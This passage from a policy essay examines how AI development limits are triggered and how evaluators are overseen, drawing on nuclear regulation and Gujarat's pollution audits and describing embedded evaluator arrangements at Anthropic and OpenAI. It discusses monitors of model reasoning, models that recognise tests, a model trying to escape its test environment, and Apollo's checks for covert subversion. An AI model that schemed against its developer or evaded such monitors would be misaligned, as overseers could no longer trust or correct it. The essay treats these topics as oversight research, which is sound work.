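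(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04.

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both log-perplexity and perplexity. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 in log-perplexity and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of 40%. The company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*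 reports that Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Part of the appeal of a limit on perplexity is the small numerical range. A developer can measure perplexity on the base model, the version before it is trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The evaluator doesn't need new tasks every few months or have to search for the best prompt. A limit on perplexity also covers gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes this point in a personal capacity, as thezvi reports.

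Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Companies would have to show progress in monitoring while current methods of auditing alignment get worse, which he expects to happen as models become more aware of being tested.

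On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they also cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause. With common standards, a cautious company would not have to fall behind its rivals.

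### Objections to the perplexity proposal

Companies split text into tokens differently, and this alone can change a model's log-perplexity, which is averaged over tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one company splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the total by bytes instead gives both models 0.2 nats, or about 0.29 bits, per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests using bits per byte to compare models from different companies.

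Bits per byte would not make scores comparable if each company used a different text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman calls that access a special case. Everyone else has to trust the published figures, because the test set is OpenAI's internal code. An independent body could test every company's base model on its own secret collection of text, but companies would first have to give it access to those models.

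More seriously, perplexity misses improvements made after the base model is finished. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. OpenAI's own graph shows how much perplexity can miss. According to thezvi, base models improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning and other later training produced most of the progress. A perplexity limit alone would have missed most of that change. It would also give a company close to the limit a reason to put more effort into later training.

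The scores don't correspond directly to any dangerous task either, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Mathematical ability jumped near a score of 0.76, but that is one company's result on one set of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI accepts that the test set is small. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it, so a limit that is 0.02 too low could matter a great deal.

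The proposal also lacks most parts of a trigger. Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Reuters found that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not say what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

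Even so, perplexity looks useful as an early warning, particularly for comparing successive models from the same company. If a new base model's perplexity is much lower than the last one's, the company could be required to run fuller tests before continuing. Measurement errors would matter much less here than under a rule that stops development at a fixed number.

### Triggers in law

Amodei published a competing proposal hours before OpenAI's post of November 30. He wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block their training or deployment, Diario TI reports. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. This wait would give evaluators a minimum amount of time regardless of the launch date. But someone would still have to define "much more capable". Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity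 figures as a step towards a common measure.

The European Union's Code of Practice is already a middle case between a company's own policy and a law of this kind. Signatories have to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also have to set acceptance criteria, the conditions under which they will treat a risk as acceptable, and should not proceed with a model that fails them. Developers choose the thresholds for both the tiers and the criteria. One might, for example, accept a model in its upper cyber tier only if outside testers cannot get past the safeguards within 200 hours.

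In May, OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an account of how its practices match the Code and California's transparency law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. These thresholds are exact, but model tests don't measure deaths, so someone has to estimate how a score on a hacking test translates into the chance of such an event. That estimate allows at least as much discretion as the word "many".

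OpenAI also keeps its older policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the older policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal limits on computing power. An auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its own rules therefore has to establish which policy applies to each decision.

### Poor measurement or a promise that could be rewritten

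Anthropic's account suggests that vague triggers failed because the science was immature, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic's biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. If this explanation is right, the remedy is better tests, and triggers should stay flexible until those tests exist.

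Anthropic and OpenAI both had a way of dealing with uncertainty, and both used it. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that a model needed them, and OpenAI restricted Astra more than three weeks before it was sure of the rating. Ambiguous evidence can explain why Anthropic's thresholds did not persuade rivals and governments to act, but not why the company had to give up the pause. Anthropic's other explanation, that one company might find the required safeguards impossible to build while others kept going, better explains that decision. The burden of taking the required action would remain even if the measurements were perfect.

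Triggers may instead fail because the companies bound by them can rewrite them, and this explanation fits the loss of the pause better. Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the higher levels, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept its promise there. OpenAI said in August, eleven days after it restricted Astra, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Revisions don't always weaken a policy, and OpenAI's monitoring rules became stricter over the summer, but a company able to change its rules during a crisis could also loosen them before a launch.

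The pauses of 2026 complicate this reading, because companies stopped work at real cost when their written policies did not clearly require it. They seem to have responded more to alarm after a visible incident than to thresholds. Alarm is a poor substitute for a trigger because it comes only after something has gone wrong, and the company decides when it is over.

I think companies' power to rewrite their policies did more damage to the demanding promises, while poor measurement mostly weakened the less demanding ones. Fixing only one of these problems would not be enough. A precise perplexity limit would not restrain a company that could raise it the week before a launch, and a legal ban on models that threaten "many" systems would still depend on who decides what counts as "many".

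## Turning a finding into an action, and who may depart from the rule

AI companies have only a few years' experience with triggers. Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has used a written table to turn inspection results into actions. It also has rules about who may depart from the table.

Critics saw the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) earlier grading system as inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). In 1998, NRC staff held a four-day workshop with hundreds of inspectors, managers, industry representatives and campaigners to discuss a replacement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The new system, called the Reactor Oversight Process, began in April 2000.

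### From a failed pump to a colour

The NRC uses two kinds of evidence, performance indicators and inspection findings. Performance indicators are figures that a plant's operator reports every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns over the past year. Fixed thresholds determine whether each indicator is green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk. Inspection findings get the same colours.

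*Nuclear Power* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how a problem at a nuclear plant becomes a finding. The inspector asks whether the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. If so, the inspector and the regional office decide whether the problem is "more than minor". If it is, it becomes a finding, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses its risk.

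For most reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the failure added to the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core.

| Colour | Added risk of core damage per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

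The limits are ten times stricter for the risk of a large, early release of radiation. Some findings, such as those about emergency planning, don't fit this calculation, so expert panels set the thresholds for them.

To take an invented case, suppose a backup cooling pump fails a test in May that it passed 60 days earlier. While the pump is broken, the risk of core damage is higher by 1 in 100,000 per year. If it broke just after the earlier test, the added risk is

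(1/100,000) × (60/365) = 1.6 in a million,

and the finding is white. If it broke halfway between the tests, the added risk is 0.8 in a million and the finding is green. Nobody saw the pump break, so the analyst's assumption about the date decides the colour. An AI auditor would face the same problem in estimating how long a faulty filter had been letting requests through. The protocol can settle this beforehand, for instance by always assuming the longest period that the records allow.

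Analysts can give similar faults different colours without being inconsistent. GAO describes two plants where faults had disabled similar pumps. One finding was green and the other white because the failures affected the plants' safety differently. The calculation depends partly on backup equipment and how long the pump was out of action.

### From a colour to an action

NRC then enters the colours in its action matrix, a table with five columns. These are the criteria as GAO described them in 2013. A "cornerstone" is one of seven safety areas, such as preventing events that could lead to an accident.

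| Column | What puts a reactor there | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One white result, or two in different cornerstones | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | Two white results in one cornerstone, any three white results, or one yellow | A broader extra inspection |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow, or a problem in column 3 that lasts five quarters or more | A comprehensive inspection, usually by a team from several disciplines |
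| 5 | NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to change or stop operations |

NRC has since changed the criteria. In NRC's 2024 manual, a reactor with two white results in the same cornerstone stayed in column 2, and a third white result moved it to column 3. NRC (2026) revised the entry criteria for columns 2, 3 and 4 again in May. Each revision applied to every plant, so NRC did not have to make an exception for any one operator.

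Suppose the inspectors present the pump finding to the operator in May and NRC confirms it as white in August. Under the 2024 manual, the finding counts from April 1, the start of the quarter in which the inspectors presented it, and puts the reactor in column 2. An appeal doesn't suspend the finding. If two more white findings in the same cornerstone count from the third quarter, the reactor moves to column 3, even if the operator passes the extra inspection of the pump later that quarter. The reactor stays there until the operator passes the broader inspection. The operator therefore can't avoid closer oversight by delaying the decision or fixing one problem at the last minute.

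Serious consequences are rare. The NRC put five of the 95 US reactors in column 2 for 2025, according to *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026).

The process is also slow. NRC has allowed up to 255 days between identifying a problem and issuing the final colour, partly so that the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference. This is tolerable because the colour mainly determines how closely NRC watches the plant. Separate rules limit how long a reactor can run with important equipment out of service, and operators must follow them whatever the colour (NRC, 2026). An AI model could be obsolete after 255 days, so an audit needs an immediate restriction when a problem is discovered as well as a slower, more careful rating.

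### Where judgment survived

The table left inspectors much freedom over what to put into it. Between 2000 and 2012, NRC's southeastern office recorded an average of 57 low-level findings per reactor, while its western office recorded 154. The western office spent somewhat more inspection time on each reactor, though less in total. It also made more findings per 1,000 hours, 8.1 compared with 3.5 in the Southeast. Some NRC officials told GAO that the western office pursued minor problems more aggressively and that managers interpreted "more than minor" differently.

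The plants also differed. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to operators with several plants, compared with 24% in the West. Such operators can share lessons and resources between plants. The figures of 57 and 154 therefore don't measure inconsistency alone. But GAO reports in its follow-up that NRC's own analysis in December 2014 confirmed that its regions applied some of the guidance differently.

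Even low-level findings could lead the NRC to declare a wider problem at a plant if four in one year had the same underlying cause, such as poor maintenance practice. Between 2001 and 2012, the NRC did so at least once at 39% of plants in the Southeast and 86% in the West.

Regions differed less on serious findings, averaging 1.9 per reactor in the Southeast and 2.2 in the West, though the Midwest was higher at 3.9. NRC officials attributed the smaller differences to the extra review that serious findings receive, which involves headquarters. That is plausible, but serious faults may also be easier to recognise, and each region had fewer than 100 serious findings in 13 years. An AI audit could similarly send only borderline and serious findings to a second reviewer.

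Shutdown, the column 5 action, is the most drastic in the table and has the least mechanical trigger. Its criteria contain no numbers. NRC must order a shutdown once it judges an operator's performance unacceptable, but that judgment depends on its confidence in the operator.

### The revision of 2026

In 2015, the NRC tried to make its regions more consistent through guidance and training. They became more consistent, but staff still considered the "more than minor" questions open to interpretation and thought the training was wearing off as inspectors left. A 2024 law and a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome.

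In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved a new test on March 25. In general, a problem now counts as more than minor only if it had some "actual impact", which the manual defines for each area. A mistake that caused an unplanned shutdown counts as more than minor, but one that might make a future shutdown more likely does not. A loss of safety margin is also minor if the equipment could still have done its job. Operators must still correct minor violations. Among other changes, the commissioners approved cutting routine inspection hours by about 38%.

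Staff justified the reduction by pointing to a long improvement in safety, including a fall of about 60% since 2000 in events that could have developed into serious accidents. But they acknowledged that they might miss hidden faults or be slower to notice early signs of decline. The official who signed for the Midwest refused to endorse the proposal, and the NRC has not published the objection to the new screening test. A review of the changes is due by December 2028.

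The new test should be easier to apply consistently, but partly because it leaves warning signs out of the findings. An AI auditor who recorded only incidents that caused damage would also miss warning signs. If a model tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the attempt has no effect outside, but it may be the most important event in the audit. A better approach is to record near misses under a separate heading and set the number that triggers a review.

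### Formal departures from the table

Under the 2024 manual, NRC may in rare cases do more or less than the prescribed action. One acceptable reason is a type of finding that the risk calculation didn't account for. The regional office writes a memorandum describing the plant's problems, the required action, the proposed alternative and the reasons for it. The director of the reactor office must agree, and NRC's executive director for operations must approve. NRC then informs the commissioners, sends the memorandum to the operator and publishes it.

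The deviation changes only the action and leaves the reactor in its column, so readers can see both how the plant performed and that the NRC made an exception. Likewise, an AI developer that releases a model despite a failed test should leave the result as "failed" and publish the decision to release next to it, because changing the result would hide the exception.

NRC staff also have to record what caused each deviation and whether the guidance should change. If the same exception keeps recurring, the rule should probably change.

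Some exceptions don't go through this procedure because the manual doesn't classify them as deviations. If an operator finds and corrects an old design fault on its own initiative, a division director can keep that finding from being combined with others in the table. This gives operators more reason to look for hidden faults. But an auditor who counted only formal deviations would underestimate how often the NRC makes exceptions.

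### When hiring managers overruled a test

NRC's procedure ensures that someone explains each exception, but not that exceptions lead to better decisions. Evidence on this comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test gave each applicant a colour, with green meaning a recommendation to hire, and managers could overrule the test.

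According to Li, Hoffman and Kahn's early abstract of *Discretion in Hiring*, the test was introduced at 131 locations at different times. This let the researchers compare places that already had it with places that didn't yet, which helps separate its effect from general changes in the job market. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article about a 2015 draft, reports that testing increased the time workers stayed in the job by 15%. Longer stays matter to the firms because replacing and training workers is expensive.

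To judge the overrides, the researchers compared managers with similar applicants. Suppose two managers each have 12 green and 8 yellow applicants for ten jobs. One hires ten greens, while the other hires six greens and four yellows. The second manager's hires should stay longer on average if that manager noticed something useful in the interviews, and leave sooner if the manager was biased or mistaken. The comparison would be unfair if the applicant pools differed, because a manager with only three green applicants has to hire people with lower scores.

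Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who hired against the test more often ended up with worse hires on average. This is good evidence that these firms gave managers too much freedom to overrule the test, but weaker evidence about any single override. The researchers did not assign overrides at random, so managers who made many may also have been worse at keeping staff. Some managers might also have valued qualities that don't affect how long people stay.

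By contrast, the pollution inspectors in Gujarat used their discretion well because they knew things about the plants that weren't in the files. An organisation can't tell whether its own overrides help unless it records them and checks how they turned out.

### Override rules for an AI audit

The more often a trigger is wrong, the more likely an override is to be right. Suppose the two test plans for the e-mail agent are each applied to 100 agents, of which 20 are bad and 80 are good. Plan A stops about 19 bad agents and 21 good ones, so more than half of its stops are mistakes. Plan B stops about as many bad agents but usually no good ones, so fewer than 2% of its stops are mistakes. A developer therefore needs much stronger evidence to override Plan B than to override Plan A. A developer that often overrides a plan as accurate as Plan B is probably releasing bad agents.

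A protocol could allow overrides only when they make the decision more cautious. This is sensible where a missed danger could kill people, but it can backfire for less serious harms, because a developer with no legitimate way to correct an obvious false alarm may dispute the measurement or rewrite the whole policy. Allowing overrides in both directions, with stricter conditions for those that permit release, keeps the exceptions visible. The time limits below are illustrative.

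| Condition | Stopping a model that passed | Releasing a model that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose it | Any member of the evaluation team | The developer's responsible officer |
| Written reasons | Within one day of the stop | Before release |
| Second signature | Within five working days, or the stop lapses | Before release, from someone outside the developer |
| Publication | In the audit report | On the day of release, without hazardous details |
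| Expiry | After 20 working days | After 30 days or at the next change to the model |
| Later check | Did further tests confirm the danger? | Did the failure recur in use or in a retest? |

The written reasons should identify something that the trigger didn't take into account. "The team is confident in the model" wouldn't qualify, but "all five failures came from a mail server that customers will not use" could, because someone can check it. The second person should be free to refuse without risking a bonus or a promotion. The exception should have an expiry date because circumstances change, and an exception that nobody has to renew can become the new rule.

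Overrides are hard to check later. People can see what happens when a developer releases a model after a failed test, but if an evaluator stops a model, nobody sees what it would have done in use, so the evaluator has to keep testing it in isolation. Suppose 5 of 20 models released by override (25%) later cause the predicted failure, compared with 4 of 80 that passed normally (5%). This comparison is unfair because the models released by override had worse scores to begin with. As in the hiring study, it is better to compare cases that looked alike at the time, such as models just above and just below the threshold. Few AI audits produce an override, so evaluators would need to pool their records to have enough cases.

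### Who can order a stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down. Outside evaluators of AI models usually have no such power, so a trigger for stopping a model has little effect unless someone who controls the model has agreed to follow it.

The American nuclear industry has an evaluator in a similar position. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO isn't a government regulator. It inspects each plant about every two years and relies on peer pressure to get plants to improve. Its ratings also affect the premiums plants pay a shared insurer for cover against certain losses, so an operator that ignores a bad rating may pay more.

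INPO keeps its reports on nuclear plants confidential because its leaders believe this makes the plants more candid, but the public can't check the reports. INPO also works alongside a regulator that can close a plant. Copying INPO for AI without such a regulator would leave out a large part of what makes plants take safety seriously.

Where there is no law, the audit contract can name a person at the developer who must stop the model when the evaluator reports a failure. It should also name a deputy in case that person is unavailable, for example at a weekend. If neither acts before the deadline, the contract can let the evaluator go directly to the board and, for serious dangers, to a government institute. Customers and insurers could also make their own contracts conditional on the model passing. None of these measures physically stops a model, but they make it harder for a developer to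 quietly ignore a failed test. Monitoring committees in clinical trials also mostly give advice, which works best when the sponsor has agreed beforehand how to respond.

### Dangers that match no trigger

An e-mail agent that deletes messages but never leaks a file would pass Plan B with a perfect score. An evaluator who can only report the score would have to approve the agent, even though nobody should use it.

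NRC's system allows for surprises. Officials told GAO that they had defined a performance deficiency broadly so that inspectors could use their judgment. After an unusual event, NRC can send a special team with a written brief for that investigation. An AI protocol can also give the evaluator the right to raise a finding that matches none of its clauses, and reserve some time and money to follow it up.

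Developers reasonably object that an evaluator who searches long enough will always find something odd. If an evaluator looks for 100 unusual patterns, and each has a 1% chance of appearing by accident, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An evaluator may also exaggerate a finding to win more work.

The remedy is to treat a surprising pattern as a reason for a new test. The evaluator would define "deletes a message without permission", set a threshold and run the agent on fresh tasks. Old runs can suggest the definition but shouldn't count towards the result. A single act can be enough without a new test if it shows that the model can do something very dangerous, such as breaking into another company's systems. The evaluator then mainly needs to confirm that the act happened and that the test software didn't cause it.

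The evaluator should be able to hold the model for a limited time while this happens. For example, one evaluator could impose a hold of two working days by describing the behaviour and the harm it might cause. A panel with members from outside both organisations could then extend the hold to 20 days for the new test, or lift it and publish its reasons. If the test confirms the danger, the panel decides what to do with this model, and the evaluators add a trigger for unauthorised deletion to the next version of the protocol.

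## Choosing, paying and re-checking the auditors

A protocol or trigger works only if the evaluator reports the test results accurately, and an evaluator who wants more work from the same developer has a reason to soften the report. The best evidence on how to counter this comes from an experiment on private auditors in Gujarat, run by the same researchers who studied the state's pollution inspections.

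### Auditors whom the plants chose and paid

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's many written rules. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured a set list of pollutants and filed the results in a standard format. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify the firm for filing false reports.

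But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably reported measurements they had never taken.

The researchers had independent engineers repeat the measurements at a sample of plants. Auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

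### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. At 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a small profit.

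The researchers also introduced back-checks, in which staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges did not audit plants of this kind, so they weren't competing with the firms they checked. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

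False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated drop from 23 percentage points to 19. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm reported more truthfully at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at plants that had hired it, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the result. Some false reporting survived the reform. Auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

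Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own, but it doesn't come from random assignment. They also argue that each change depends on the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor can still take a bribe. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements still has a reason to skip them.

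The 80% figure is not a forecast for AI audits. Auditors in Gujarat were inventing data, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do so. AI evaluators' conflicts of interest mostly concern access, scope and what they may publish. AI audits may also be harder to re-check, because two competent teams may disagree about how to measure a model's abilities, whereas a second engineer in Gujarat could take the same reading at the same chimney.

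The regulator could also act on accurate reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. The threat of such penalties may be why the plants responded by polluting less, but AI companies rarely face a comparable one.

### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on September 18, more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out what would make such work credible. The Forum is the association behind the AEF-1 standard. Its letter has five conditions:

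1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, which may say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
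4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators, for example by suing them, and the funding is secure even if the findings are unwelcome.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Under these conditions, payment would no longer depend on a favourable report, which was the crudest incentive in Gujarat. But companies would still choose their evaluators, and the signatories don't ask for back-checks. Several of them work for organisations that companies might embed as evaluators, which may help explain why the letter is stricter about developers than about checking evaluators' work.

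### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and internal-system access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to the team much as they would to colleagues. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

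METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Like pre-set triggers, these terms limit Anthropic's freedom to hide an embarrassing result.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of evaluator. The lowest tier investigates narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, and only the top tier also gets employee-level access. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's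 August risk report. It therefore lacks the editorial control that the Forum considers a minimum, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But banks don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that the team is too small. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and so to miss things. Random sampling would help METR decide what to read, but it wouldn't give the team more time to read it.

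METR's funding protects its independence better than its selection by invitation does. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its list of posts. If METR fell out with Anthropic, it would lose access and free use of models, but it could still pay its staff.

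METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March and May 2026. Repeated reviews help evaluators know where to look, but Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat's limit of three consecutive years was meant for a market with dozens of firms. There are so few AI evaluators that rotating the individuals on a team would be more practical than rotating firms.

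### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Sam Altman had promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI now offers access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the evaluation. It says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord.

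| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training and help correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment will cover monitoring | The first assessment covers a single run |
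| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance |

OpenAI often also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and picks which of its employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article draws heavily on announcements by the company and the assessors. It also cites OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and decide which experiments to do.

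The restriction on conversations could cause evaluators to miss problems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter someone with a complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

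Goodfire's work resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, compares this work to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a whole but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

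### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the closest of the four to an audit against stated criteria. It concerns "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer's intentions or controls. Apollo will examine whether

1. training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
2. strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it;
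3. models have not attempted it during internal use; and
4. the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first claim requires access to training data, rewards and earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not enough to assess the risk of scheming. A model that recognises a test could behave well in it, while the training records might still show that it was rewarded for deception.

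The third claim depends on the fourth, because a year of internal use without an alarm is weak evidence if the monitors miss most subversive reasoning. Apollo could estimate how often they miss it by planting known examples in the logs. If the monitors caught all of 100 varied examples, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate would be about 3%, although real subversion might be harder to spot than the planted examples.

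The published claims contain no such numbers. The words "strong" (for tests) and "detectable" (for reasoning) leave room for judgment, which is reasonable in a four-month pilot on a new subject. Apollo and OpenAI could still agree, before Apollo sees the main evidence, on what would refute each claim, and publish the date of that agreement.

### Redactions and omissions

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo itself for reasons of security, intellectual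 property or technical feasibility.

A stricter rule applies to information from conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report if no other evidence exists.

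Under an earlier arrangement, OpenAI was supposed to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR (2026) calls this limit an "informal understanding", and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The review left METR's conclusions unchanged, but readers can't know what a less confident evaluator would have left out to avoid a dispute.

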